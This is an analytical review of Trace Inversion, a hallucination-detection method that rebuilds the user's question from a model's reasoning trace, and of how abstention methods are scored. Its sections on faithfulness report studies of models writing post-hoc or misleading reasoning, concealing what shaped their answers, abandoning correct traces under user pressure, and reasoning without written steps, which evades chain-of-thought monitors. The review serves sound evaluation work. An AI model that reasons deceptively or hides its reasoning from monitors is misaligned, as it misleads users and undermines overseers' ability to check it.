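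The film results need some caution because the rule for labelling hallucinations was strict. The researchers divided the number of names that appeared in both the answer and the true cast by the number that appeared in either, and counted any score below 80% as a hallucination. Their example answer for *Jumanji* lists more than twenty actors, so a model that correctly named only the five leads would have been marked as hallucinating. The 87% rate for Llama 2 7B therefore probably includes incomplete answers as well as invented ones.

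GPT-3 made no mistakes on capitals, and for the Llama models even a direct comparison of the question's embedding with the answer's had an AUROC of at least 0.95, so the task was too easy to test the method well. With one embedding model, the direct comparison ranked Llama 2 7B's answers almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.957, but a badly placed threshold left its balanced accuracy at only 0.548. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of hallucinations caught and the share of good answers let through, so a detector that always gave the same verdict would score 0.5.

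Yehuda and colleagues set their thresholds on the Quora question pairs, which are labelled as duplicates or not. Such a threshold suits comparing two questions better than comparing a question with an answer. Their value of 0.91 would not transfer to Trace Inversion either, because they used a different embedding model and their rebuilding model learned a fixed wording from example questions, such as "What actors played in the 1995 movie Jumanji?" Trace Inversion gives no such examples, so a faithful reconstruction may be worded quite differently from the original and score lower.

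### What the trace adds and what it hides

Rebuilding the question from the answer works when the answer fits only one question. A capital points to one country, and a long cast list usually points to one film. An author and a year may fit several books, which could be why the book scores were lower. Yehuda and colleagues say their method is limited when an answer fits many questions. For example, "100 mg" could be a dose for a dog of any weight, or the amount of caffeine in a drink. A trace for the dosing question would also contain the drug, the rate and the assumed weight.

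But the trace can also make the question too easy to rebuild. Suppose a model starts its trace by noting that it needs the cast of *Jumanji*, then lists actors from another film. Someone rebuilding the question from the trace would copy the title, so the false answer would pass the check. If they saw only the list of actors, they would probably name the other film, which would reveal the error. Rebuilding from the answer is therefore better at catching false facts, while rebuilding from the trace is better at catching changed questions. InterrogateLLM, the older method, was not tested on unanswerable questions, so its results do not show how well it would handle missing information.

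The two methods share a weakness when the same model answers the question and rebuilds it. Yehuda and colleagues found cases where a model invented an answer and then produced the original question from it. Adding other models reduced the problem. On the film task, though, a model was not consistently worse than other models at checking its own answers. With the temperature held constant, GPT-3 was the best single rebuilder for its own answers, scoring 0.790. On Llama 2 13B's answers, GPT-3 scored 0.819 and Llama 2 13B scored 0.790.

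Repeating the reconstruction helped a little. In the same constant-temperature tests, using five reconstructions instead of one raised GPT-3's score on its own answers from 0.755 to 0.790. With all three models rebuilding, the gain was between 0.005 and 0.019. Trace Inversion rebuilds the question once. A few repeats might make it more reliable, but Gourabathina and colleagues used a default temperature of 0.1, at which the repeats would be nearly identical.

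### The cost in model calls

Gourabathina and colleagues report that Trace Inversion takes three prompts to a language model. These match the steps of writing the trace, rebuilding the question and making the yes-or-no judgement. The full method also runs Granite Guardian, itself an 8-billion-parameter language model, and computes two embeddings, which take very little compute by comparison.

For a reasoning model, the first call adds no computation, because the model generates a trace anyway. The method therefore adds two calls and one run of Granite Guardian. The rebuilding call processes the whole trace but generates only a question, and models process text much faster than they generate it. The two comparisons process only the two questions and can be brief, as long as Granite Guardian runs in the mode that outputs a verdict without reasoning first.

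A system can avoid some of these calls by running the embedding check and Granite Guardian first and asking for the yes-or-no judgement only when they disagree, because two matching votes settle the outcome. Gourabathina and colleagues also suggest using a single check to save calls. With the embedding check alone, the only extra call to a language model is the one that rebuilds the question.

Other methods need more calls. COOPERATE, one of the methods Gourabathina and colleagues compare against, has the model write background knowledge in three domains, review the answer using each passage and then reach a verdict. This takes about seven calls after the answer. InterrogateLLM makes five calls with one rebuilding model and fifteen with three, though its answers were short. A single round with three models took up to two seconds on one A100, a data-centre graphics processor.

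The delay may matter more to users than the number of calls. Trace Inversion can't start until the trace is complete, and the system must withhold the answer until the vote is finished. The model therefore still reasons in full about questions it should have declined at the start.

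## When the trace does not show which question was answered

A poorly reconstructed question can match the user's question when it shouldn't, letting a wrong answer through, or differ when it shouldn't, making the system abstain when its answer was right. These mistakes are in addition to the errors that even a perfect reconstruction would miss, where the model answers the user's question but gets it wrong.

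### Traces that repeat the question

A reasoning trace often starts by going over what the user asked. *AbductionBench* (2026), a test of finding the best explanation for a set of observations, tracked what eight language models wrote at each stage of their traces. On average, the models mentioned the observations mostly in the first fifth and settled on an explanation in the last fifth.

The start of a trace may repeat the user's question almost word for word, and a later step may change it. Because Gourabathina and colleagues ask for the "initial" question, the rebuilding model may copy this opening and ignore a later assumption, such as a dog's weight, and the method would then miss the error.

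To check for copying, a practitioner can delete the sentences in the trace that restate the question and rebuild the question from the rest. If the similarity between the rebuilt and original questions then drops mainly for wrong answers, copying was hiding cases where the model answered a different question. If it drops just as much for right answers, the rest of the trace doesn't identify the question well enough, and deleting the restatement would only replace missed errors with needless abstentions.

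### Traces that leave out details

A trace can also contain too little to rebuild the question. If the model writes only "5 × 12 = 60", the reconstruction will probably differ from the original, and the system will withhold a correct answer.

Long passages cause the same problem. Suppose a user supplies a 300-word story and asks why one character left. A good trace may include only the two sentences that matter, so the reconstructed question lacks most of the story. The embedding similarity may then be low, and the yes-or-no judge may label the context as different. Those two votes are enough to cause a needless abstention, even though Granite Guardian would flag nothing as unsupported.

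If a length limit, such as the 1,024 tokens in the published test, cuts off the step that changes the question, the check can miss the error.

Sorting the results by length helps to reveal both problems. Needless abstentions clustered among short traces or long passages suggest missing details, while missed errors clustered among traces at the length limit suggest truncation. One possible remedy for long passages is to show the rebuilding model the passage but not the question, although it might then guess an obvious question from the passage alone.

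### Mistakes by the rebuilding model

Even with a complete trace, the rebuilding model can reconstruct the wrong question. It may write the familiar version of a puzzle when the trace correctly followed an altered one, which causes a needless abstention. It may also leave out an odd assumption in the trace because users rarely include such assumptions in their questions, which causes a missed error.

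Gourabathina and colleagues suggest that reconstruction needs a stronger model, because Trace Inversion did particularly well with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and gpt-oss-120b. But they used the same model to write the trace and to rebuild the question, so better traces could also explain the result. Keeping the traces fixed and changing only the rebuilding model would separate these two explanations.

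A practitioner can run a similar check on a small scale, using traces that a person has confirmed are sound and complete. Any mismatch on these must come from the rebuilding model or the comparison, and reading the rebuilt questions will usually show which.

### Right answers with faulty traces

Sometimes the reconstruction correctly shows that the trace changed the question, but the answer is still right. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) gives an example from a set of artificial word problems. The problem defines one quantity as 7 more than "Owl's Organs", but the trace adds 7 to "Owl's Cells". Both happen to be 0, so the answer is correct. A question rebuilt from this trace would contain the wrong condition, so the system might abstain even though the answer is correct.

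*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) looked at 24 traces that contained a reasoning error but ended in the right answer. In eight, the error was in a line of reasoning that the model was only exploring or that it later repaired. Seven errors concerned side claims, and another seven were slips in arithmetic or algebra that didn't affect the answer. Only two traces lacked a valid argument for the answer. The count of eight is the least certain, because annotators disagreed most about how to judge exploratory reasoning.

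These cases appear among the right answers that the system withheld. A practitioner can check whether the steps that led to each answer use the changed detail. If the detail often appears only in abandoned attempts, the rebuilding prompt should tell the model to ignore those attempts.

### Whether the trace reflects how the model got its answer

Trace Inversion relies on the trace being faithful, meaning that it shows what the model did. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) defines faithfulness as the extent to which the written steps correspond to the reasoning that produced the answer.

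*FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) describes two ways a trace can be unfaithful. In post-hoc reasoning, the steps justify an answer the model had already chosen. In a spurious chain, the steps look coherent but have no causal connection to the question or the answer. Post-hoc reasoning is more likely to cause missed errors, because the question rebuilt from a justification written for the user's question will match the user's question. The question rebuilt from a spurious chain could be different even when the answer is right.

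*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) includes a test for post-hoc reasoning that cuts the trace after each sentence and makes the model answer at that point. If the answer stops changing early on, the model probably didn't need the later steps. The paper cautions that post-hoc reasoning isn't always unfaithful, so an answer that settles early suggests, but doesn't prove, that the trace is unfaithful.

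### Opposite questions, same answer

Arcuschin and colleagues looked for unfaithful traces without planting hints in the prompt or editing the model's output. They built 4,834 pairs of yes-or-no questions that compare the same two things in opposite orders, such as "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?", so one answer in each pair must be yes and the other no. They collected ten responses to each question from each of 15 frontier models.

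A pair counted as unfaithful only if it met three conditions:

- The model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points.
- The model leaned toward yes or no on that whole type of question, by at least 5 points from an even split.
- The question it did worse on was the one whose correct answer went against that lean.

By this standard, 13.49% of pairs were unfaithful for GPT-4o mini and 7.42% for Claude 3.5 Haiku. The rates for reasoning models were much lower, at 0.37% for DeepSeek R1 and 0.04% (two pairs) for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a budget of 1,024 reasoning tokens. These are shares of question pairs under strict conditions, so they don't measure the share of individual traces that are unfaithful.

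In one pair of questions, the researchers first asked Gemini 2.5 Flash whether the Ajay River in India is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. The model compared the hemispheres and correctly answered no in 198 of 200 responses. When they reversed the question, it incorrectly answered no in 126 of 200. In one of those traces, the model's reasoning was that the two places were too far apart for "south of" to mean anything in practice.

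A question rebuilt from that trace might include the words "in any practical sense", which would reveal the change. But in about half of the unfaithful pairs (a median of 52% across models), the model changed its facts rather than its line of argument. For example, it might give a film two different release dates so that it could answer yes both times. The rebuilt question would still ask which film came out first, so it would not reveal the error.

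Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge that changing the wording may instead change which facts the model recalls. Their evidence against this includes probes that partly detected the lean in the model's activations before it began to reason. Either way, a practitioner can find these errors by asking the reversed question, if the question has a natural reverse.

The study also found that more reasoning reduced abstention. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave at least one "unknown" response to 27.1% of the questions with a budget of 1,024 tokens, but to only 6.5% with 64,000 tokens. The share of unfaithful pairs rose slightly with the larger budget. Reading the responses, the researchers found questions that the model had declined for lack of information at the smaller budget but answered with made-up reasons at the larger one.

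They conclude that traces are often more useful for discounting unreliable answers than for certifying correct ones. For Trace Inversion, this means that a mismatch is a reason to doubt the answer, but a match is only weak evidence that the answer is right.

### Changing the answer by changing the trace

A trace can influence the answer without being a full account of how the model reached it. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this influence in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* by inserting sentences into traces. They used 50 requests for lists of five, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. Each list had an item that models almost always include, such as Einstein for the scientists.

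The inserted sentence told the model to leave that item out. An "extreme" hint gave hatred of humans as the reason, while a "plausible" hint gave a milder one, for example that political propaganda had co-opted Einstein's name. The researchers collected 100 responses per request from each of three models, with no hint, an extreme hint and a plausible hint, 45,000 in total. After each response with a hint, they asked the model why the item was missing. The last two columns show how often it gave the inserted reason.

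| Model | Item included, no hint | Item included, extreme hint | Item included, plausible hint | Reason admitted, extreme hint | Reason admitted, plausible hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.7% | 26.4% | 43.6% | 5.1% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 99.8% | 8.1% | 7.1% | 17.9% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 99.6% | 7.8% | 13.9% | 1.0% | 14.2% |

The first three columns are encouraging for Trace Inversion. Text in the trace clearly affected the answer, and rebuilding the question from such a trace could well produce a request for five great scientists other than Einstein. But the researchers wrote the hints themselves, so the experiment doesn't show that a model normally writes down everything that affects its answer.

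DeepSeek-R1 still included the item in 43.6% of its responses to plausible hints. If the reconstructed question kept the exclusion in those cases, the system would abstain even though the hint had not changed the answer.

The last two columns are a reason why reconstruction should use the original trace and not the model's later explanation of which question it answered. With extreme hints, the models failed to give the real reason more than 90% of the time overall, and often made up another, such as wanting a diversity of fields. The true disclosure rate may be somewhat higher, because a response counted only if it gave the inserted reason and presented it as the model's own.

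### A right trace with a wrong answer

The final answer can also contradict the trace. In *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) tested how a model responds when a user challenges its correct answer eight times without offering new evidence. The challenges included expressing doubt, citing experts and suggesting a wrong answer.

In one case, the question was where tonsillar tissue is commonly found, and the correct option was C. When asked "Are you sure?", Qwen3-32B worked through the question again and concluded in its trace that the answer was C, but then told the user it was D.

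To measure how often this happened, the researchers had a language model read each trace without the question and report the answer the trace reached. They then looked at the first round in which the model's final answer turned wrong. The table shows results for Qwen3-32B on 700 questions from each source. The researchers compared reasoning on and off only for the two multiple-choice sets.

| Questions | Answers that turned wrong, reasoning on | Trace still right in those cases | Answers that turned wrong, reasoning off | Trace still right in those cases |
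|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge, four options | 12.0% | 50.7% | 30.1% | 12.8% |
| MMLU-Pro, up to ten options | 17.5% | 50.0% | 37.1% | 14.6% |
| General knowledge, no options | 25.4% | 55.1% | | |
| GSM8K | 4.3% | 32.0% | | |

Li and colleagues conclude that having a separate reasoning trace causes the gap between trace and answer. The effect looks smaller in the counts than in the percentages. On the four-option questions, the first wrong answer followed a correct trace in about 34 of 67 cases (50.7%) with reasoning on and 23 of 179 (12.8%) with it off. The percentage rose mostly because reasoning prevented many ordinary reversals, which reduced the total number of cases.

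Trace Inversion will probably miss these errors. The trace addresses the right question and answers it correctly, so the reconstructed question will match the original. Comparing the trace's answer with the final answer would catch many of them and takes only one short model call. When GPT-4o repeated the reading for 100 such cases, it found the same answer in 86, no clear answer in 13 and a different answer in one.

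When the trace and the answer disagree, it is better to abstain than to change the answer. When the researchers regenerated answers to match the trace, accuracy fell by 2.6 points on the four-option questions and 1.7 points on MMLU-Pro. After repeated challenges, the traces contained both the right answer and the user's wrong suggestion, and the regenerated answer was often the wrong one.

The study doesn't measure how often this happens when a user asks a single question and doesn't argue. Most of the evidence comes from one family of models. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b showed the same pattern, but on only 14 and 17 reversed answers.

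### Reasoning that the model doesn't write down

Newer models can solve harder problems without writing out their steps. The UK's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models before release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening. In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues add that some are weakening faster than they expected. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news article about the findings, GPT-6 Astra solved, without written working, mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, while the limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes.

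OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links this ability to better pretraining and some changes in model design. It also finds that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can make models better at controlling what they write in their traces. The researchers call both measures imperfect but expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their traces.

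If a model assumes the dog's weight and multiplies without writing either step, its trace may give the dose only as "about 100 mg", and the rebuilding model can't recover the 20 kg. If the trace also restates the user's question, the rebuilt question would match it and the check would miss the error. If the trace contains very little, the system could abstain because it can't rebuild the question, even though it hasn't detected the assumed weight.

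A practitioner can check for this by running the same questions with written reasoning turned off. If accuracy hardly changes, the model doesn't need the trace for those questions, so a match between the rebuilt and original questions is weaker evidence that the model answered the right one. However, *Monitoring Monitorability* found that longer traces are usually easier to monitor and that frontier models are generally, though not perfectly, monitorable. Trace Inversion may therefore work better on hard questions with long traces than on easy ones the model can answer immediately.

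### When only a summary is available

Many users of commercial models can't see the full trace. *Beyond Training* (2026) compared what providers offered in May 2026. OpenAI returned summaries of the reasoning and a count of the tokens used, but not the trace. Anthropic's interface had settings for full text and for summaries, but its Fable and Mythos models omitted the reasoning by default. Google displayed the model's thinking in its Agent Studio console. Hao and colleagues left closed models out of their experiments because they couldn't access the traces.

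A summary can cause a missed error by leaving out the assumed weight, or a needless abstention by leaving out details of the original question. It may also describe the user's request in its first line, which makes the request easy to copy.

There is some evidence that summarising a trace makes it less useful. In *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested whether a monitor could catch models carrying out hidden side tasks. Access to the trace raised the catch rate by more than 50 percentage points for GPT-5 but by much less for Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose traces METR could see only as summaries. However, the monitor already caught Claude very often without the trace, so it had less room to improve.

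A practitioner could measure the loss directly by running Trace Inversion on full traces from an open model and on another model's summaries of those traces. These summaries would only approximate a commercial provider's, since the provider may use different instructions.

When several checks point to problems, it makes sense to start with the earliest step. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) recommends this for monitoring in general, describing monitoring as a chain of five conditions that must all hold. For Trace Inversion, improving the rebuilding prompt will help little if a summary has already removed the assumption.

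### Whether correlation is enough

A defender of Trace Inversion can reply that the method can work with unfaithful traces as long as they differ, on average, between right and wrong answers. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) uses a compatible definition of monitorability: how accurately a monitor can predict a given property of a model's actions. Here the property would be whether the answer is wrong.

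*AbductionBench* offers some support. Traces that ended in wrong answers contained more unresolved contradictions from the first steps, and more uncertainty and backtracking around the middle. But the study compared traces from the same dataset, not traces for the same question, and harder questions could produce both messier traces and more wrong answers. The trace might then indicate little beyond the question's difficulty.

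A better test would compare several responses to the same question. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) has a useful design for this, in which a monitor reads the trace without the final answer and predicts whether the model will give a misleading answer instead of acknowledging missing information. A separate grader then labels the final answers.

Researchers could test Trace Inversion by sampling 20 responses to each underspecified question and keeping the questions that produced both abstentions and definite answers. They would then count how often the reconstructed question was further from the original when the model answered than when it abstained. A result near 50% would mean that the method detects only differences between questions. They could repeat the test with right and wrong answers to answerable questions, and check whether rebuilding the question works better than simpler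 signals, such as trace length or a model's direct judgement of the trace.

This would show whether the method predicts errors, but not why. To find out why, researchers could use the approach of Hao and colleagues and insert a known assumption into the trace. In the prednisone example, they might insert a weight of 20 kg in some traces and 30 kg in others. If the answer changed from 100 to 150 mg, the trace would have influenced it, and they could check whether the reconstructed question contained the inserted weight. If the method predicted errors well but rarely recovered the weight, it would be working for some reason other than query misalignment.

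## Scoring an abstention method

Whether a detector looks like an improvement depends on the measure, because it can make the answers a user sees more reliable and still make more bad decisions than a system that never abstains.

### Four outcomes

Scoring starts from the answer the model would have given without the detector. Abstaining counts as the positive decision, so a true positive is a wrong answer that the system withheld.

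| | Model's answer is right | Model's answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| System answers | True negative (TN) | False negative (FN) |
| System abstains | False positive (FP) | True positive (TP) |

If a question has no correct answer, any definite answer to it counts as wrong.

Feng, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Don't Hallucinate, Abstain*, define several measures based on these outcomes. Gourabathina and colleagues use two of them to score Trace Inversion:

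Abstain Accuracy = (TP + TN) / (TP + TN + FP + FN)

Reliable Accuracy = TN / (TN + FN)

Abstain Accuracy is the share of all decisions to answer or abstain that were right. Reliable Accuracy is the share of the answers given that were correct, so it excludes questions on which the system abstained.

### A detector that loses to never abstaining

Suppose a model gets 85 of 100 questions right. If it never abstains, it scores 0.85 on both measures. This always-answer baseline equals the model's ordinary accuracy. Now suppose a detector flags 25 of the answers, 10 of which are wrong.

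| | Always answer | With the detector |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers given (TN) | 85 | 70 |
| Wrong answers given (FN) | 15 | 5 |
| Right answers withheld (FP) | 0 | 15 |
| Wrong answers withheld (TP) | 0 | 10 |
| Share of questions answered | 100% | 75% |
| Abstain Accuracy | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Reliable Accuracy | 0.85 | 70/75 = 0.93 |

The detector carries information, since 40% of the answers it flags are wrong, compared with 15% of all answers. But Abstain Accuracy penalizes withholding a right answer as much as giving a wrong one. The detector's score differs from the baseline by (TP − FP) divided by the number of questions, here (10 − 15)/100, or −0.05. A detector beats the baseline only if more than half of the answers it flags are wrong, which gets harder as the model improves.

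Reliable Accuracy has the opposite weakness. A system that answered a single question and got it right would score 1.0.

A paper that reports Abstain Accuracy therefore also needs to report the always-answer baseline, and one that reports Reliable Accuracy needs to report the share of questions answered. Without the baseline, a score of 0.80 looks good beside another method's 0.75, although both are worse than having no detector.

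### Recovering the baseline from published scores

A system that never abstains has an Abstain Accuracy equal to the model's accuracy. The metric therefore depends on how well the model performs on the dataset, although Feng and colleagues describe it as independent of that performance.

Their results make it possible to calculate the missing baselines. They also report Effective Reliability, which is (TN − FN) divided by the number of questions. It always equals Abstain Accuracy plus the model's accuracy minus 1, so any two of these three figures are enough to calculate the third. In the worked example, Effective Reliability is 0.80 + 0.85 − 1 = 0.65.

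One of their methods, COMPETE, shows the model passages supporting different answers and abstains if the model usually changes its answer. With ChatGPT on MMLU, COMPETE had the highest Reliable Accuracy of any method, 0.947. Its Abstain Accuracy was 0.602 and its Effective Reliability was 0.306, which together imply that ChatGPT's accuracy without abstention was about 0.70. Always answering would therefore have scored about 10 points higher than COMPETE on Abstain Accuracy.

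The share of questions answered also follows from these figures:

share answered = (Abstain Accuracy + accuracy − 1) / (2 × Reliable Accuracy − 1)

For COMPETE on MMLU, this gives 0.306/0.894, or 34%. On Knowledge Crosswords, a set of questions that require combining several facts, COMPETE had a Reliable Accuracy of 0.875 with ChatGPT but answered only about 5% of the questions. Feng and colleagues reasonably recommend COMPETE where reliability matters most, but few products could decline 95% of requests. The formula is unstable when Reliable Accuracy is near 0.5 because the denominator is then near zero.

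Some methods beat the baseline of always answering. One sampled several solutions and abstained when too few agreed. Its Abstain Accuracy with ChatGPT on MMLU was 0.743, about 6 points above the baseline.

Abstaining on every question earns a score equal to the model's error rate, so it is a strong baseline when the model is usually wrong. Mistral 7B got only about 11% of Knowledge Crosswords right, so always abstaining would have scored about 0.89. None of the methods that Feng and colleagues tested scored above 0.81.

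The mix of questions can have the same effect. *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification* (Hintsanen, 2026) tested a gate that blocks an answer when its combined score for consistency and support in the supplied text is too low. Only 10 of the 50 test questions called for an answer, so always abstaining would have scored 80%. The gate alone scored 76% to 82%, depending on the model. Combining it with an instruction to abstain raised the score to at least 96%, a clear improvement over always abstaining.

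### Measures that do not depend on one threshold

AUROC measures how well a detector's score ranks wrong answers as more suspicious than right ones, without fixing a threshold for abstaining. It also doesn't depend on how many of the answers are wrong, which makes it useful for comparing detectors across models of different ability. But users can't work out from AUROC alone how many errors to expect.

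A detector that outputs only "answer" or "abstain" has only one operating point. Counting ties as half, its AUROC is the average of the share of wrong answers it catches and the share of right answers it lets through. The detector in the worked example has an AUROC of (10/15 + 70/85)/2, or 0.75, which is well above chance, yet it does worse than always answering. Trace Inversion's majority vote is also a yes-or-no output, although one could rank answers by the number of votes against them.

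A risk-coverage curve shows what each threshold would cost. Coverage is the share of questions answered, and risk is the share of those answers that are wrong, or 1 minus Reliable Accuracy. To draw the curve, one ranks the answers from least to most suspicious and calculates the risk at each level of coverage. Suppose the detector from the worked example produces a score, with these invented results at four thresholds:

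| Coverage | Right answers given | Wrong answers given | Risk | Abstain Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 85 | 15 | 15.0% | 0.85 |
| 90% | 82 | 8 | 8.9% | 0.89 |
| 75% | 70 | 5 | 6.7% | 0.80 |
| 50% | 48 | 2 | 4.0% | 0.61 |

The same ranking scores higher than the always-answer baseline at 90% coverage but lower at 75%, so the earlier score of 0.80 was partly due to the threshold. Withholding answers at random would leave the risk at 15% at every coverage level, while a perfect detector would reduce it to zero at 85% coverage.

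The area under this curve is a common summary, and lower is better. However, it depends on the model's accuracy and includes levels of coverage that nobody would use. Comparing the risk of two methods at the same coverage is easier to interpret, but at low coverage the estimate depends on very few errors. In the last row, for example, one more wrong answer in place of a right one would raise the risk from 4% to 6%.

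### Putting a price on wrong answers

The best point on the curve depends on how bad a wrong answer is. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer loses L points. In the worked example, always answering scores 85 − 15L and the original detector scores 70 − 5L, so the detector is worth using if L is above 1.5. The detector scores 65 against 70 for always answering at L = 1, and 55 against 40 at L = 3.

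Effective Reliability is this score at L = 1, averaged over the questions. For a fixed set of model answers, it ranks detectors in the same order as Abstain Accuracy. Using Abstain Accuracy therefore amounts to setting the penalty for a wrong answer equal to the reward for a right one. That penalty may suit a trivia app, but it is far too lenient for a question about a dog's medication.

Ordinary right-or-wrong grading sets L at 0, so it encourages guessing, as does training that rewards only correct answers. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum et al., 2025) proves that under such grading abstaining is never the best response, whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers.

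Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks. Nine used right-or-wrong grading and gave no credit for "I don't know". The exception, WildBench, has a language model grade replies from 1 to 10, but its rubric may still rank an abstention below a fair reply that contains hallucinations. They conclude that adding a few specialised hallucination tests will change little while the main leaderboards reward guessing, and that the main benchmarks should penalise errors.

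The proof concerns what the scores reward, not how strongly developers respond to them. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a plain-language article about the research, acknowledges that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations. The argument also depends on developers choosing models and training methods by their leaderboard scores, which is plausible, but the benchmark survey doesn't measure it.

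Kalai and colleagues also want each question to state its scoring rule. The instruction would tell the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold t, because a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. Thresholds of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9 correspond to penalties of 1, 3 and 9 points. (The 2025 paper prints a penalty of 2 for 0.75, but its formula gives 3.) A good model can adapt to any penalty that is stated. When the penalty is hidden, a model that abstains often and one that rarely abstains may each score best under a different rule, though neither is told which one applies.

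A follow-up in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), tried this on 4,326 factual questions from SimpleQA, using four models that were at the frontier in late 2025. It also tested a simple way to reduce hallucination, in which the model answers twice and abstains if it judges the two answers inconsistent. Each cell shows the score without this check, then with it.

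| Model | Accuracy, rule not stated | Score at L = 1, rule not stated | Score at L = 1, rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The check lowered every model's accuracy and raised every score that included a penalty. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it. Stating the rule on its own also raised GPT-5's score, from 0.05 to 0.18. But the models didn't adapt enough to higher penalties. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, so they would have scored higher by abstaining on every question.

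Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that real users rarely state a confidence threshold, so a model that does well under stated rules may still misjudge the stakes in ordinary use. Their 2025 analysis also leaves out errors that depend on context missing from the prompt, such as whether a question about phones meant mobiles or landlines. Someone has to decide which replies to an underspecified question are mistakes before a penalty can be applied.

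### Labelling multiple-choice answers

Multiple-choice tests are easy to score because a program can compare the chosen option with the answer key. Scoring becomes harder when one of the options is "cannot be determined", because choosing it is both an answer and a way of declining to answer.

The BBQ question about the grandson and grandfather booking a cab has such an option. Suppose the model chooses it and the detector lets the reply through. There are three ways to score this:

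- If the option counts as the right answer, the result is a true negative.
- If the model has abstained by choosing it, the result is a true positive.
- If the question calls for abstention and anything the detector lets through counts as an answer, the result is a false negative.

Gourabathina and colleagues label BBQ questions with missing or ambiguous context as cases for abstention. They also say that a system should abstain when the model's answer would be wrong. Both rules call for abstention if the model names the grandfather, but only the first does if it chooses "cannot be determined", because that answer is right. On a benchmark with many such questions, the same behaviour can raise or lower a method's score, depending on which rule the scoring code applies.

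In one of their methods, Feng and colleagues avoid the ambiguity by adding a "none of the above" option to every question and always treating it as an abstention. The extra option changes the question, though, so finding out what the model would have answered without it requires a separate run.

Lucky guesses also distort the labels. Withholding such a guess counts as a false positive, even though the user had no good reason to trust the answer. Running the model several times on each question and scoring the question by how often the model is right would reduce this noise.

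Gourabathina and colleagues count replies without a recognisable choice as wrong, so a detector gets credit for withholding them even if it detected nothing about the reasoning. They report that this affected fewer than 3% of responses, so the distortion is limited, but it could still matter when two methods are a few points apart.

### Judging free text

Fixed rules work poorly for free text because people and models can decline in many ways. Hintsanen counted a reply as an abstention only if it began with "abstain". One test asked models 100 questions from TruthfulQA, a set about common misconceptions, without supporting text, and counted any reply that didn't begin this way as a hallucination. Even "I don't know" or a correct answer from memory would count as a hallucination. Three models that were not told to abstain had a hallucination rate of 100%. A model that always abstained would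 get a perfect score, so the test measures whether a model follows a format more than whether it can tell when an answer is unsupported.

The alternative is an automatic judge. For AbstentionBench, Kirichenko and colleagues used Llama 3.1 8B. They labelled 300 replies by hand, using half to develop the judge and half to test it. Larger judges were no more accurate overall but made different mistakes:

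| Judge | Agreement with people | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 88% | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 88% | 0.94 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o | 89% | 0.96 | 0.77 |

Measured against the human labels, the small judge found more of the real abstentions but raised more false alarms.

With about 150 test replies, the margin of error on 88% is roughly 5 points. All the labelled replies came from GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, which are not reasoning models, so the judge may do better or worse on replies from reasoning models.

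If the judge errs at the same rates on every model, it will understate differences between them. The published figures imply that the small judge also mistakes about 9% of ordinary answers for abstentions. If two models actually abstain on 70% and 50% of unanswerable questions, the judge would report about 61% and 46%, shrinking the gap from 20 points to 15. It could create a false gap only if it misjudged one model's replies more often, for example because they were longer or hedged differently.

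The judge's prompt also includes a label for whether the question calls for abstention, with a warning that the label may be wrong. If the judge relies on the label in borderline cases, it will tend to classify responses as abstentions when abstaining was appropriate and as answers when it was not. That would make every model look better at abstaining than it is. Leaving the label out would remove this risk.

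Kirichenko and colleagues use a separate judge to decide whether answers to answerable questions are correct. Kalai and colleagues point out that a language model that grades answers may sometimes accept a confident bluff. If this happened when scoring a detector, a justified abstention would be counted as a false positive.

### A checklist for a fair comparison

- Run every method on the same questions and, where possible, on the same model answers. Set all thresholds on other data.
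- Give the scores for always answering and always abstaining beside Abstain Accuracy.
- Give the share of questions answered beside Reliable Accuracy.
- Report answerable and unanswerable questions separately.
- Show a risk-coverage curve, or scores at penalties chosen before the test.
- State how the scoring treats "cannot be determined", unreadable replies and replies cut off by a length limit.
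- Check any automatic judge against human labels on replies from the models under test.
- Give a margin of error for the difference between methods, not only for each score.

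## Reading the results on nine question-answering datasets

Gourabathina and colleagues compared Trace Inversion with five other abstention methods, using four models and nine datasets. Trace Inversion had the highest Abstain Accuracy in 33 of the 36 combinations of model and dataset. But the paper doesn't report how often the models were right when they answered every question, so a high score alone doesn't show that the method is better than never abstaining.

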